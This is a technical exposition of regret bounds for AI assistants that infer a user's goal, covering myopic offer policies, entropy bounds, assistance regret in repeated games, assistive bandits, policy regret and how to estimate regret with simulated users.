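Fern and Tadepalli analyse a simple policy. The assistant keeps a list of the goals still possible, meaning those for which everything the user has done so far was acceptable. It offers the action that is acceptable for the largest share of these goals, weighted by their prior probability. They call the policy myopic because the assistant considers only the next offer.

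Suppose the user rejects an offer and does something else. There are two cases:

1. The offer suited goals with at least half of the list's probability. The rejection removes all of those goals, so at most half remains.
2. The offer suited less than half. The user's own choice can't have suited more, or the assistant would have offered that instead. Only goals that it suits stay on the list, so again less than half remains.

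After n rejections, the goals on the list have a combined prior probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal is always on the list, so P(g) ≤ 1/2ⁿ, which means that n is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging over goals gives

expected regret ≤ H(P) = sum over g of P(g) × log₂(1/P(g)).

H(P), the entropy of the prior, measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero when the assistant knows the goal and highest when all goals are equally likely.

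With eight equally likely folders, log₂ 8 = 3, so the user rejects at most three offers, however many steps the search takes. If four folders have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the limits are 1, 2, 3 and 3 rejections, and expected regret is at most 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75. Finding the folder with yes-or-no questions, starting with the most likely one, would also take 1.75 questions on average. Fern and Tadepalli call the result satisfying because the user would have to convey as much information to state the goal outright.

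### When the assistant has the wrong prior

If the assistant weights the goals by some other distribution Q, the same argument limits the rejections to log₂(1/Q(g)). The average over the true prior is then at most H(P) + D(P‖Q), where

D(P‖Q) = sum over g of P(g) × log₂(P(g)/Q(g))

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. An assistant that treats the four folders as equally likely has a limit of log₂ 4 = 2 for each of them. Its expected regret is thus at most 2, and the wrong prior has added 0.25 to the bound.

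The bound is worse when the assistant is confidently wrong about which folders are likely than when it treats them all as equally likely. If it has the order backwards and assumes 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the bound rises to 2.625. If it gives probability zero to a folder that the user might want, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Equal weights also limit regret to log₂ of the number of goals in every episode, whatever the true prior is. Suppose four folders, A to D in order of probability, lie along one path. At the first level the user opens A or goes deeper, at the second the user opens B or goes deeper, and the third has C and D. Under the true prior, the two choices at each level are equally likely. If the assistant breaks these ties by always offering the folder in front of the user, a user who wants A rejects no offers and a user who wants D rejects three. An assistant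 with equal weights offers to go deeper at the first two levels, and no user rejects more than one offer. Both assistants average 0.875 rejections, so here the wrong prior leaves the average unchanged and reduces the worst case from three rejections to one.

### The same eight folders, arranged four ways

To get a lower bound, Fern and Tadepalli arrange the goals as the ends of a path that splits in two at every level. Eight equally likely folders make three levels, and the user is equally likely to accept or reject each offer, so any assistant has an expected regret of 1.5. In general, the expected regret on such a task is half of log₂ of the number of goals.

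Other tasks with eight equally likely goals are easier. The table assumes that each goal leaves the user one acceptable action at each point and that the assistant doesn't randomise.

| Arrangement of the eight folders | Lowest expected regret | Lowest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side in one place | 0.875 | 1 |
| Along a single path | 0.875 | 1 |
| Two groups of four | 1.25 | 2 |
| Two choices at each of three levels | 1.5 | 3 |

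An average of 1.5 rejections is therefore the best possible result in the last arrangement but a poor one along a single path. Entropy is 3 bits in every row, so we can't use it to tell the arrangements apart.

Fern and Tadepalli prove that the myopic policy achieves the lowest expected regret for users like these. The user will do the same thing next whatever the assistant offers, so the assistant has no reason to make a worse offer now to get a better position later.

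The last column is the tree rank. The user's possible routes form a tree in which each end point has rank 0. Each junction has the highest rank among its branches, plus 1 if two or more branches tie for the highest. In a predictable world, the rank at the start is the smallest maximum regret any assistant can achieve. The assistant achieves it by always offering the branch with the highest rank. A user who takes a different branch adds one rejection, but that branch ranks lower than the junction, so fewer rejections can follow. Computing the ranks, from the end points back to the start, takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

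Randomising improves these guarantees. In the last arrangement, an assistant that tosses a coin at each level has an expected regret of 1.5 with every user, whereas one that doesn't randomise can have a regret of 3. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result of this kind for a learner that predicts yes-or-no answers to questions picked by an adversary. The result uses trees of questions in which each path fits at least one possible rule. Without randomising, the learner's best guarantee is the depth of the deepest such tree whose branches all have the same length. With randomising, it is half the largest average depth among all these trees.

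### Closing the gap between the bounds

For eight equally likely folders, the upper bound is 3 and the lower bound is 1.5. Fern and Tadepalli called this gap an open problem in 2010, and the 2014 paper repeats this. An older inequality about prediction errors closes the gap if the assistant uses its full belief instead of the coarse list.

In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire study a learner that predicts yes-or-no labels and show that its expected number of mistakes is at most half the information, in bits, that the labels carry. Hellman and Raviv had already related error to remaining uncertainty for any finite number of hypotheses in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970).

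The argument also applies to offers. Let p be the probability that the user will accept the best available offer, given everything the assistant has seen. The probability of a rejection is then 1 − p.

- If p is at least 1/2, finding out whether the user accepts is worth p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits on average, which is never less than 2(1 − p).
- If p is below 1/2, any action the user takes suits goals with a combined probability of at most p. Seeing it is worth at least log₂(1/p) bits on average, which is again never less than 2(1 − p).

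The assistant therefore learns at least two bits about the goal per expected rejection. The user has only H(P) bits to reveal, so expected regret is at most H(P)/2. For eight equally likely folders, this is 1.5, which matches the lower bound. The original proof counts only what the assistant learns from rejections, but accepted offers also narrow down the goal, without adding regret.

If each goal leaves the user one acceptable action, and the goal doesn't affect how the world responds, the coarse list and the full belief are the same, so the original myopic policy already satisfies the tighter bound. It may not when a goal leaves the user several acceptable actions. Suppose a user wants file W with probability 0.52, or X, Y or Z with probability 0.16 each. Only the work folder leads to W. Each of three other folders leads to X, Y and Z, but people who want X habitually open the first, people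 who want Y the second, and people who want Z the third.

The assistant offers the work folder, and 48% of users reject it. If one of them then opens the first of the other folders, an assistant that knows the habit can tell that the user wants X. An assistant using the coarse list still treats X, Y and Z as equally likely, since all three files are there. If one shortcut inside suits both Y and Z and another suits X, the myopic policy offers the wrong one. If the other two folders are laid out the same way, its expected regret is 0.48 × 2 = 0.96. This exceeds half the entropy, which is 0.88, while an assistant with the full belief has a regret of only 0.48. The coarse list does have one practical advantage, since nobody needs to know how often people choose each acceptable action.

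The tighter bound limits the unavoidable regret, so an evaluator can treat any regret above it as avoidable. With eight equally likely folders, the bound is 1.5 rejections, so an assistant that averages 2.5 could have avoided at least one rejection on average. An average below 1.5 doesn't show whether the assistant could have done better, because the arrangement of the folders might have allowed 0.875.

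### Good help is easy to compute and the best help is not

The myopic policy needs little more than a running list, but finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, as in the general model, even when every offer is free. The proof turns a logic problem into an assistance task. The assistant and a random process take turns setting variables to true or false, and the user's goal is one of several conditions on those variables. The user accepts every offer before the last and rejects the last only if the condition has failed, when it is too late for the assistant to use the information. Deciding whether an assistant can be sure of avoiding that rejection requires solving the logic problem.

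Only a single rejection is at stake in that construction. An assistant can therefore have low regret in a task whose optimum nobody can compute, but removing the last bit of regret is difficult.

In a predictable world, the difficulty of finding the best policy depends on how many acceptable actions the user has in each state for each goal. With one, the tree rank quickly gives the policy with the smallest maximum regret. With two or more, up to some fixed number, minimising the maximum regret is NP-complete and minimising expected regret is NP-hard. The user will then take whichever acceptable route the assistant suggests, so the assistant has to consider where each offer leads. In the doorman's grid, there are often two equally short ways to a goal. Fern and Tadepalli show a starting corner from which a good sequence of doors limits regret to 1, while opening the door to the right first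 allows a regret of 2.

### Where the bounds stop working

Small changes to the rules have limited effects on the bounds. If a wrong offer also distracts the user, and this counts as a loss of c, each rejection adds 1 + c to regret instead of 1, and the upper bounds grow by a factor of 1 + c. Fern and Tadepalli list Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip" among the programs that fit their model, but its critics would probably say that its wrong offers were distracting enough to put c well above zero. If some offers are worth more than others, Fern and colleagues multiply the entropy bound by the largest bonus, but they have no equivalent of the tree-rank result.

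When help is irreversible, regret can grow with the length of the episode. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the assistant must open one of two gates before the user has done anything. Opening one gate locks the other for good, and the user gains 1 per step for m steps only if the right gate is open. The assistant lacks only one bit of information, yet every policy has an expected regret of m/2. Fern and colleagues avoided this problem in a cooking task by barring their assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl, because pouring could not be undone.

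Where the designer can't remove such actions, the assistant has to weigh them. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of doing this in puzzles with locked doors. One method samples a goal from the assistant's belief and follows the best plan for it, which can put another likely goal out of reach. The other minimises the expected cost over all goals and keeps both likely goals within reach. But in the one puzzle where the system misjudged the goal, the expected-cost method failed, while the sampling method sometimes helped. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) studies machines that can ask a mentor what to do before acting in worlds where some mistakes are permanent.

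Uninformative users cause large regret even if every mistake is reversible. If a user behaves identically under two equally likely goals and never reacts to what the assistant does, the assistant is still guessing at the last step, and regret again grows to m/2. The helper-action rules prevent this because a rejection is a reaction. They also assume that users recognise good help. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant only gives advice, which the user can ignore, and it must infer the user's biases as well as the objective. A rejected suggestion may mean the suggestion was wrong or that the user misjudged it.

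The original proof fails if the user slips even once. If a user who wants folder D clicks on C by accident, the assistant permanently drops D from the coarse list and may go on making wrong offers until the episode ends. The remedy is to lower a goal's weight after a mismatch instead of deleting the goal. Filmus and colleagues analyse the equivalent prediction problem, in which n experts each predict a series of yes-or-no answers and the best expert is wrong at most k times. Here each expert would stand for a goal and predict what a user with that goal does next, so k is the number of slips. The best possible learner makes k mistakes plus a number that grows in proportion to √(k log n) + log n. An assistant that knew the goal but couldn't foresee the slips would also make the k mistakes, so only the remaining mistakes come from not knowing the goal.

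## How regret grows over repeated interaction

A user who wants one folder can lose only a limited amount, because the assistant learns from each rejected offer. Someone who uses the same assistant for years makes thousands of separate requests, and small losses can keep adding up. The relevant measure is then how total regret grows with the number of rounds, T.

Total regret is linear if it grows in proportion to T, which means the user keeps losing the same amount per round. It is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A taxi that takes route B on every trip with the bold passenger has linear regret of 2 per trip, or 2,000 after a thousand trips. If it switches to route A after five such trips, its total regret stays at 10.

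| Total regret after T rounds | Per round, T = 100 | Per round, T = 10,000 | Per round, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, however large T is | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| (ln T)² | 0.21 | 0.0085 | 0.0002 |
| √T | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| T^(3/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 × T | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Researchers call an algorithm with sublinear regret "no-regret", although its total regret may rise without limit, as √T does. The growth rate is also a poor guide to regret over short runs. After 100 rounds, the linear rule in the last row has the same total regret as the √T rule and less than two other sublinear rules.

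In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how fast language models' regret grew over repeated decisions. The models' regret grew sublinearly in many problems, but GPT-4, a leading model at the time, failed to achieve this in some simple ones. A finite test can only suggest a growth rate, since the trend might change later.

Vanishing regret means only that the machine eventually does as well as its benchmark, which in repeated play is usually the best fixed choice in hindsight.

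### A guarantee with a discount

In each round of the game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the user sees a preference and acts, and the assistant responds to the action. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant learns the size of the reward, but not what another response would have earned. Suppose the user presses one of two buttons and the assistant brings tea, coffee or water. If it brings tea and earns 0, it can't tell whether the user wanted coffee or water. An adversary may choose the preferences, but must fix the whole sequence before play begins.

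The paper defines assistance regret with a factor α between 0 and 1:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair in hindsight) − (total reward achieved).

Setting α = 1 gives the assistance regret used so far. The main results use α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.632). For this weaker target, the paper gives efficient algorithms whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The rate improves to √T if the human and the assistant agree on a code before they start.

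On the drinks panel, the best fixed pair earns 2/3 per round and an informed machine earns 1, but the discounted guarantee approaches only 0.632 × 2/3, or about 0.42 per round. A pair that earned 0.42 in every round would have no regret by this measure, yet it would earn 0.25 less per round than the best fixed pair and 0.58 less than the informed machine. The guarantee does exclude the pair that uses only one button and earns 1/3.

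The discount is there for computational reasons. Suppose a canteen can prepare 50 meals, each of which pleases some customers, and the ordering panel has ten buttons. The best code assigns the buttons to the ten meals that together please the most customers. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a share 1 − 1/e of the best total. An efficient learner with sublinear assistance regret for an α above 1 − 1/e could solve this NP-hard problem. The paper concludes that no such learner exists unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods could solve many problems that seem intractable.

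A simple method reaches this share in the canteen. It picks the meals one at a time, always choosing the one that pleases the most customers who don't yet have a meal they like. With k buttons, each pick reduces the remaining gap to the best total by at least 1/k. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. The paper's algorithm is more elaborate, but it relies on the same diminishing returns.

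The discount is unnecessary for small problems, because a planner can compare every joint policy. The drinks panel has 2³ × 3² = 72 of them. With 20 preferences, 20 drinks and ten buttons, there are about 10³³, which is too many to compare.

### Why changing the code is expensive

To derive the rates, the paper imagines a central planner who chooses both players' rules before each round and sees the preference afterwards. Assistance regret is then at most the sum of two parts, plus a small allowance for the chance that the planner switches unusually often:

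- The planner's external regret is its shortfall from the best single pair of rules in hindsight, with that pair's reward multiplied by α.
- The assistant's tracking regret is its shortfall from a benchmark that may change its rule a limited number of times, here as often as the planner does.

The planner's calculation depends only on past preferences, so the human can do it and then follow the human's half of the plan. The assistant never sees its half and has to find it by trial and error. For each button, it keeps a separate record of which drinks have earned a reward.

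Suppose the planner starts with the left button meaning tea and later changes it to mean water. The assistant will keep bringing tea until it has failed enough times. Each change of plan causes another run of failures, so the human should change the code rarely and the assistant should adapt fast.

The planner changes its plan roughly √T times. A good tracking algorithm that faces S changes has regret of about √(T × S), so with S = √T its regret is about T^(3/4).

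If the players have agreed on a code in advance, the human can announce a change and spell out the new rule with a string of button presses. There are only nine ways to assign three drinks to two buttons, so four presses are enough to name any rule. The assistant then doesn't need to experiment after each change, and regret falls to √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Whether players can reach this rate without prior agreement is an open question.

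Both rates describe behavior over a very long run. To find the guaranteed reward, we subtract each bound from 0.42T. With two buttons, three drinks and every hidden constant set to 1, the T^(3/4) bound is larger than 0.42T for about the first ten billion rounds, so it guarantees no reward until then. The √T bound is larger for about the first ten million. Bounds like these are often pessimistic and the algorithms may learn much faster, but the theorems don't establish that.

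The guarantee also covers a pair of algorithms, one of which the human has to follow. That algorithm requires the human to recalculate a code from all their past preferences before pressing a button, which few people would do.

Finally, the preferences must not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The two players choose their rules separately, so with three drinks and two buttons there is always a drink that they get right at most half of the time. An adversary who has watched the earlier rounds can make that drink the preferred one in each new round. The players then earn at most 1/2 per round, while the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight earns at least 2/3, so regret with α = 1 averages at least 1/6 per round, however long they play.

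With the discount, the target is only 0.42 and there is no regret in this example. But the same argument shows a permanent loss when there are five or more drinks and one fewer button than drinks. Somebody who has just had tea may well want water next, even though users are not adversaries.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Some users are still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a multi-armed bandit, a set of options called arms whose average rewards are unknown at first. In each round the human suggests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another. Only the human sees the reward. Regret is the best arm's average reward minus that of the arm pulled, summed over rounds.

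A human who already knows the best arm and sometimes slips is easy to help. The robot pulls whichever arm the human has suggested most often, and its expected regret stays finite however long play lasts. With two arms, which the human suggests with probabilities f₁ and f₂, the limit is

(difference between the arms) ÷ (√f₁ − √f₂)².

Suppose a taxi passenger names the right route on 80% of trips. On average, a car that always obeyed would lose a fifth of the difference between the routes on every trip, while a car that took the route named most often so far would lose at most five times that difference in total. If the passenger is right only 60% of the time, this limit rises to about 50 times the difference.

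The same car can fail with a passenger who is still learning. Suppose the passenger has tried both routes and hit a traffic jam on the better one. The passenger then names the worse route and the car takes it, so neither gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of trap can give the pair linear regret. To avoid it, the robot can try every arm occasionally, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise follow the majority of the human's suggestions. Average regret then approaches zero if the human most often suggests the arm with the best results so far.

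The human who learns best alone is not always the easiest to help. For example, when rewards are 0 or 1, a human might follow "win-stay-lose-shift", repeating an arm after a 1 and suggesting a different one at random after a 0. Acting alone with two arms that succeed 80% and 40% of the time, this human would spend a quarter of all rounds on the worse arm, so regret would grow by an average of 0.1 per round indefinitely.

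With a robot, however, the strategy encodes each reward in the human's next suggestion. The human suggests the same arm again if the reward was 1 and a different arm if it was 0. The robot can therefore reconstruct every reward and pull the arms that an optimal learner would. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret possible for anyone who sees the rewards directly.

They also prove a minimum for how much the human must communicate. If the robot pulls a wrong arm with probability at most f, the human's actions so far must carry at least

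(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which of the N arms is best. For an error rate of 5%, this is 8.5 bits with 1,024 arms and 0.9 bits with four. With two arms it is negative, so the bound has no force. The human can't pass on what nobody has observed, so the robot also has to make sure that each arm gets enough trials.

Chan and colleagues' main experiment used four arms with random success rates. They trained a neural network to help each of several simulated learners, and averaged regret over 100,000 runs of 50 rounds. Win-stay-lose-shift with help had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. Help raised its reward by 3.75, so its regret without help must have been a little over 7. Across about a dozen strategies, the correlation between assisted regret and the information in the first five actions was −0.82.

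These results depend on the robot knowing how the human learns, since help based on a wrong assumption was often worse than none. They also depend on the robot being able to overrule a bad suggestion before it does harm. In another version of the game, the robot must either pull an arm itself or let the human pull one, so it can observe the human only by accepting the human's choice. This makes win-stay-lose-shift less attractive. The trained robot first tries the arms on the human's behalf, then watches what the human picks, then settles on one arm.

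*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner follows a particular strategy and requires only that its regret is sublinear. The total regret of an observer who always copies the learner's previous choice then exceeds the learner's by at most 1, because the observer makes the same choices one round later. Sublinear regret also rules out the trap in the taxi example, because a learner stuck on the worse route would have linear regret.

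But no method is guaranteed to recover the learner's full reward function. A passenger who settles on route B over route A reveals that θ is above 1/60, but not whether it is 0.02 or 0.05. If route C opened, with its mean of 10 and variance of 1,000, a passenger with θ = 0.02 would want it, but one with θ = 0.05 would not.

### When the user would have reacted differently

A hindsight benchmark usually replaces the machine's actions and leaves everything else as it was. With a user who reacts to the machine, this can describe a history that could never have happened. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore distinguish two measures. Let x₁ to x_T be the machine's actions, and let the loss in round t, written f_t, depend on all the actions up to then. For a fixed alternative action y,

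external regret = sum over t of [ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y) ]

policy regret = sum over t of [ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − f_t(y, …, y) ],

and each measure uses the y that makes it largest. External regret imagines a machine that secretly plays y while the user goes on reacting to the real actions. Policy regret imagines playing y from the start, with the user reacting to that.

Suppose a user always wants folder A but turns suggestions off for good if the first one is wrong. An assistant that starts with folder B earns nothing in later rounds, whatever it offers, so its external regret stays at the 1 it lost in the first round. Its policy regret grows by 1 every round, because an assistant that had offered A from the start would still be earning.

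An algorithm can keep its external regret low by provoking bad reactions. If one action always leads to a round in which every choice loses 1, an algorithm that repeats that action keeps losing 1, but every alternative would have lost the same amount in those rounds. Arora and colleagues call this "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether no policy regret implies no external regret. A small example shows that it need not. Suppose an assistant can either do a task for a student or explain it. Doing the task earns 0.2 more in the current round, but explaining it earns 0.5 more in the next round, when the student knows more.

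| Assistant | Reward per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does the task | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Always explains | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

An assistant that does the student's task has lower external regret than one that explains it, because doing the task earns more reward in any given round. The assistant that explains has lower policy regret and serves the student better. Training an assistant to minimise external regret would produce one that never explained anything.

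Policy regret is harder to control. Arora and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, some pattern of reactions makes its policy regret grow linearly. Their proof uses an opponent who, like the user with the off switch, keeps penalizing the algorithm for its first move.

A guarantee is possible if reactions depend only on the last m rounds. The algorithm can then repeat each choice for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and judge it by the average loss over the block. Only the first m rounds of a block are affected by earlier choices. If an ordinary algorithm has regret √J after J rounds, the version with blocks has policy regret of at most

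√(T × τ) + T × m/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the effect of the after-effects but leave fewer chances to learn. With a million rounds, a memory of three rounds and blocks of 100, the three terms are 10,000, 30,000 and 100, which add up to about 0.04 per round. For T rounds, the best block length is about T^(1/3), which makes policy regret grow as T^(2/3).

Assistance regret avoids part of this difficulty because its benchmark includes a choice of the human's rule as well as the machine's. The human algorithm behind the theorems also depends only on past preferences, not on what the assistant does, so the assistant's tracking regret compares it with something that could have happened. If the user changed habits in response to the assistant, the comparison might be with something that could not have happened.

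### Benchmarks for people who plan ahead

Some users react both to what the machine has done and to what they expect it to do later. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a designer who sends recommendations to a receiver without knowing the receiver's beliefs. In one example, a company sells access to a language model and earns more whenever a customer continues, whether or not the answer will be good. The two sides want different things, so this is not an assistance game, but the choice of benchmark raises the same problem.

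Li and Lin define two benchmarks, both for a designer who knows the receiver's beliefs. The static benchmark is T times the best result for a single period. The dynamic benchmark is the best total over all T periods when the receiver responds to the whole plan. It is never lower than the static benchmark, since the designer can always repeat the best single-period plan.

In the worked example, three states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the receiver earns 1 for picking the action that matches the state. The designer earns 1 if the receiver picks the first action, 1/2 for the second and nothing for the third. The static benchmark is 0.7 per period.

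Over two periods, the designer can average 0.775 if the receiver values both periods equally. In the first period, the designer always recommends the first action, which earns the designer 1 and the receiver 0.2. In the second, it gives much more useful recommendations, which earn the designer 0.55 and the receiver 0.8. A receiver who disobeys in the first period gets no information in the second, so it guesses in both periods and earns 0.5 each time. The receiver's total is 1 whether it obeys or disobeys, so it has no reason to disobey.

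A designer who repeated the single-period plan would have no static regret but a dynamic regret of 0.15 over the two periods. With 20 periods and a receiver who values each period at 0.7 times the one before, the dynamic benchmark falls to 0.7279 per period, because the receiver values later compensation less.

The designer uses a binary search to learn the receiver's beliefs. It chooses a recommendation that the receiver will follow only if a certain belief is on one side of a cutoff, then moves the cutoff according to what the receiver does. A receiver who plans ahead might act against their immediate interest to mislead the designer, so the designer waits m periods before using the response. If each period is worth γ times the one before, the later gain from a deception is at most γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.7 and m = 20, this is less than 0.002.

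The search takes about log T steps, with a wait of about log T periods after each, so regret grows only as log² T against either benchmark. If the receiver is perfectly patient, waiting does not deter deception, and every algorithm has linear regret. In an assistance game, by contrast, the user has no reason to deceive a machine that shares the user's aim.

All of this regret belongs to the designer. In the two-period plan, the receiver averages 0.5, the same as with no information at all.

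### Help without working out the objective

Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, describe a helper that uses the user's reactions to help them. Both the helper and the user aim to minimise a cost that only the user knows. The helper sees the user's actions but never the cost, and it doesn't try to infer the cost function. One possible application is an exoskeleton that supports a person as they walk but can't measure their effort.

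Isa (2026) sets out the algorithm on a poster about the same work. Let x be the user's action and u the helper's. The helper announces a rule under which u changes in proportion to any change in x, and keeps to it for a while. The user adapts to the rule however they like. The helper then tries a rule with a different slope, starting from wherever the pair has ended up.

Suppose the user's cost is (x − 3)² + (u − 2)², and the pair starts at x = 3 and u = 0, where the cost is 4.

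1. The helper's first rule is u = x − 3. The user's best response is x = 4, which makes u = 1 and reduces the cost to 2.
2. The helper's second rule is u = 5 − x, which also passes through the current point. The user's best response is x = 3, which makes u = 2 and reduces the cost to 0.

The user can always keep u the same by leaving x unchanged, so a user who responds optimally never ends up worse off under a new rule. The helper gives the user new ways to improve by trying different slopes.

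Isa proves that the expected gap between the cost and its minimum shrinks by at least a constant factor with each new rule. Mathematicians call this linear convergence, which is easily confused with linear regret, a far worse result. If the factor is 1/2 and the gap starts at 4, the gaps, including the first, add up to at most 8, however many rules follow. This total excludes whatever the user loses while adapting to each rule.

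If the user's responses are noisy, the gap shrinks only to a fixed floor, so the guarantee allows a small loss in every round, however long the interaction lasts. Steeper rules raise this floor because they amplify the noise, but shallower rules shrink the gap more slowly.

The proof assumes that the cost function is smooth and that its slope is never close to zero except near the minimum, so the user can't get stuck away from it. It also assumes that the helper's rules cover enough directions and that the user keeps adapting to a single, stable objective. The method would not help the assistant on the drinks panel, which faces a new preference in every round.

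Isa and colleagues tested the algorithm with a simulated agent that balances a pole on a cart, and with 80 people, ten for each starting point. They report that it converged consistently in both experiments. The helper reached good joint behaviour without learning the objective, much as an observer can copy a learner's best action without recovering the learner's reward function.

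## Estimating regret in simulation and with real users

So far we have worked out the taxi's regret by arithmetic, because we knew each route's mean and variance and each passenger's type. An assistant that writes software or builds houses faces too many situations for that, so an evaluator has to run it many times and estimate its regret from the results. With simulated users, whose types the evaluator sets, the procedure is as follows:

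1. Fix the set of types and the prior before testing any machine.
2. Draw types from the prior, or use every type if there are only a few.
3. Compute the benchmark for each type, or approximate it.
4. Run the tested machine with the same types and the same random seeds. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and using it again reproduces the same traffic.)
5. Judge both by the true type's criterion and subtract.
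6. Report the average regret, the regret of each type and an interval that allows for sampling error.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. A car that mistakes its cautious passenger for a bold one would put the cost of route A at 34, but the evaluator has to use 50, the actual cost to this passenger. The evaluator also needs many trips with each type of passenger, because variance can't be estimated from a single trip.

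### Noise can be larger than the regret

Suppose the evaluator tests a car that always takes B and carries equal numbers of bold and cautious passengers. The car's true average regret is 1, but the standard deviation of a trip's cost is 20 on route A and 10 on route B.

The bold passenger's regret of 2 is the hard part to estimate, because the benchmark car takes A. If costs are normally distributed and each car drives in its own simulated traffic, estimating this regret with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 53,000 trips per car. (The true value lies within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time.) If both cars instead drive in the same traffic, and a bad day on one route is an equally unusual bad day on the other, much of the noise cancels in the subtraction and about 12,000 trips are enough.

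With the cautious passenger, both cars take route B. When simulated in the same traffic, they have identical costs on every trip, so the estimated regret is exactly 0. In separate traffic, the estimate would typically be off by 0.17 even after 10,000 trips. An evaluator who can read each route's mean and variance from the simulator's settings doesn't need to simulate any trips.

The interval must also account for the random choice of passengers. Suppose the evaluator draws 20 passengers and simulates a million trips with each. The traffic noise almost disappears, but the sample might contain 13 bold passengers instead of 10, which would raise the average regret from 1 to 1.3. The standard error is still 0.22. The evaluator can remove this error by weighting the average regret of each type by its prior probability.

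Maximum regret is harder to estimate than the average. If 100 types all had a true regret of zero and each estimate had a standard error of 1, the largest estimate would be about 2.5. To avoid this upward bias, the evaluator can find the worst type with one set of seeds and re-estimate its regret with a fresh set. Sampling can also miss the worst type. A type that makes up one user in 1,000 is absent from a sample of 500 about 61% of the time.

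### When the benchmark is not good enough

Evaluators usually have to approximate the benchmark. Suppose the planner behind the informed car mistakenly sends one in five cautious passengers down route A. The benchmark's average cost is then 38 instead of 37, so a car that always takes B, whose average cost is also 38, appears to have no regret. If the planner misroutes half of the cautious passengers, the benchmark's average cost rises to 39.5 and the same car appears to have a regret of −1.5.

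An evaluator can tell from the negative figure that something is wrong, but the zero looks like a perfect result. Calculating regret separately for each type would reveal both problems. In the first case, regret is 2 for the bold passenger and −2 for the cautious one. If the benchmark is an omniscient assistant, negative regret for any type means that the benchmark is poor or that there is sampling error, though it need not mean either with a same-information or hindsight benchmark.

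This happened in Chan and colleagues' experiments on the assistive bandit, in which a robot helps a human who is still learning which option is best. They trained a neural network to help a simulated human who already used a nearly optimal learning rule, and its help lowered the human's reward by 0.71 over 50 rounds. A robot that obeyed the human would not have lowered the reward, so its regret against the trained network would have been −0.71.

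An easy fix is to use the best result that any policy has achieved for each user type, including the tested machine's, as the benchmark. This prevents negative regret, but the estimate may still be too low because a better policy may exist. A benchmark computed with knowledge of future random events as well as the user's type gives an estimate that is too high, so the two estimates give a range for the true regret.

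The benchmark can also look too good if the evaluator picks whichever route did better in a set of simulated trips and then scores it on those same trips, because part of that route's advantage is luck. Here too, the remedy is to score the route with fresh seeds.

### Simulated humans who behave as the assistant expects

A simulated user has to follow some rule of behaviour. If the assistant's designers assumed the same rule, a test with that user can't show how well the assistant would help people who behave differently.

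Chan and colleagues tested for this by training one robot for each of six simulated humans and then pairing every robot with every human. The humans used these strategies to choose among four arms:

- Greedy picks the arm with the best results so far, except for an occasional random choice.
- Win-stay repeats an arm after a success and switches after a failure.
- Thompson picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best.
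- Optimistic favours arms that might turn out to be very good, with some randomness.
- Gittins is the nearly optimal learning rule.
- Informed already knows the best arm but sometimes slips.

The table gives the change in the human's total reward compared with playing alone. Regret falls by the same amount as reward rises.

| Actual human | Robot assumes greedy | Win-stay | Thompson | Optimistic | Gittins | Informed |
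|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

The robot helped five of the six humans when its assumption about the human was right, but when that assumption was wrong, the human did worse with the robot than alone in 16 of 30 pairings. Testing each robot only with the human it expected would have missed all 16 failures.

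Watching the human can even make the robot's belief less accurate. In a separate test, a robot watched five actions by a learner and assumed the learner already knew the best arm. For three of the five learning strategies, the robot then gave the true success rates a lower probability density than it had before watching.

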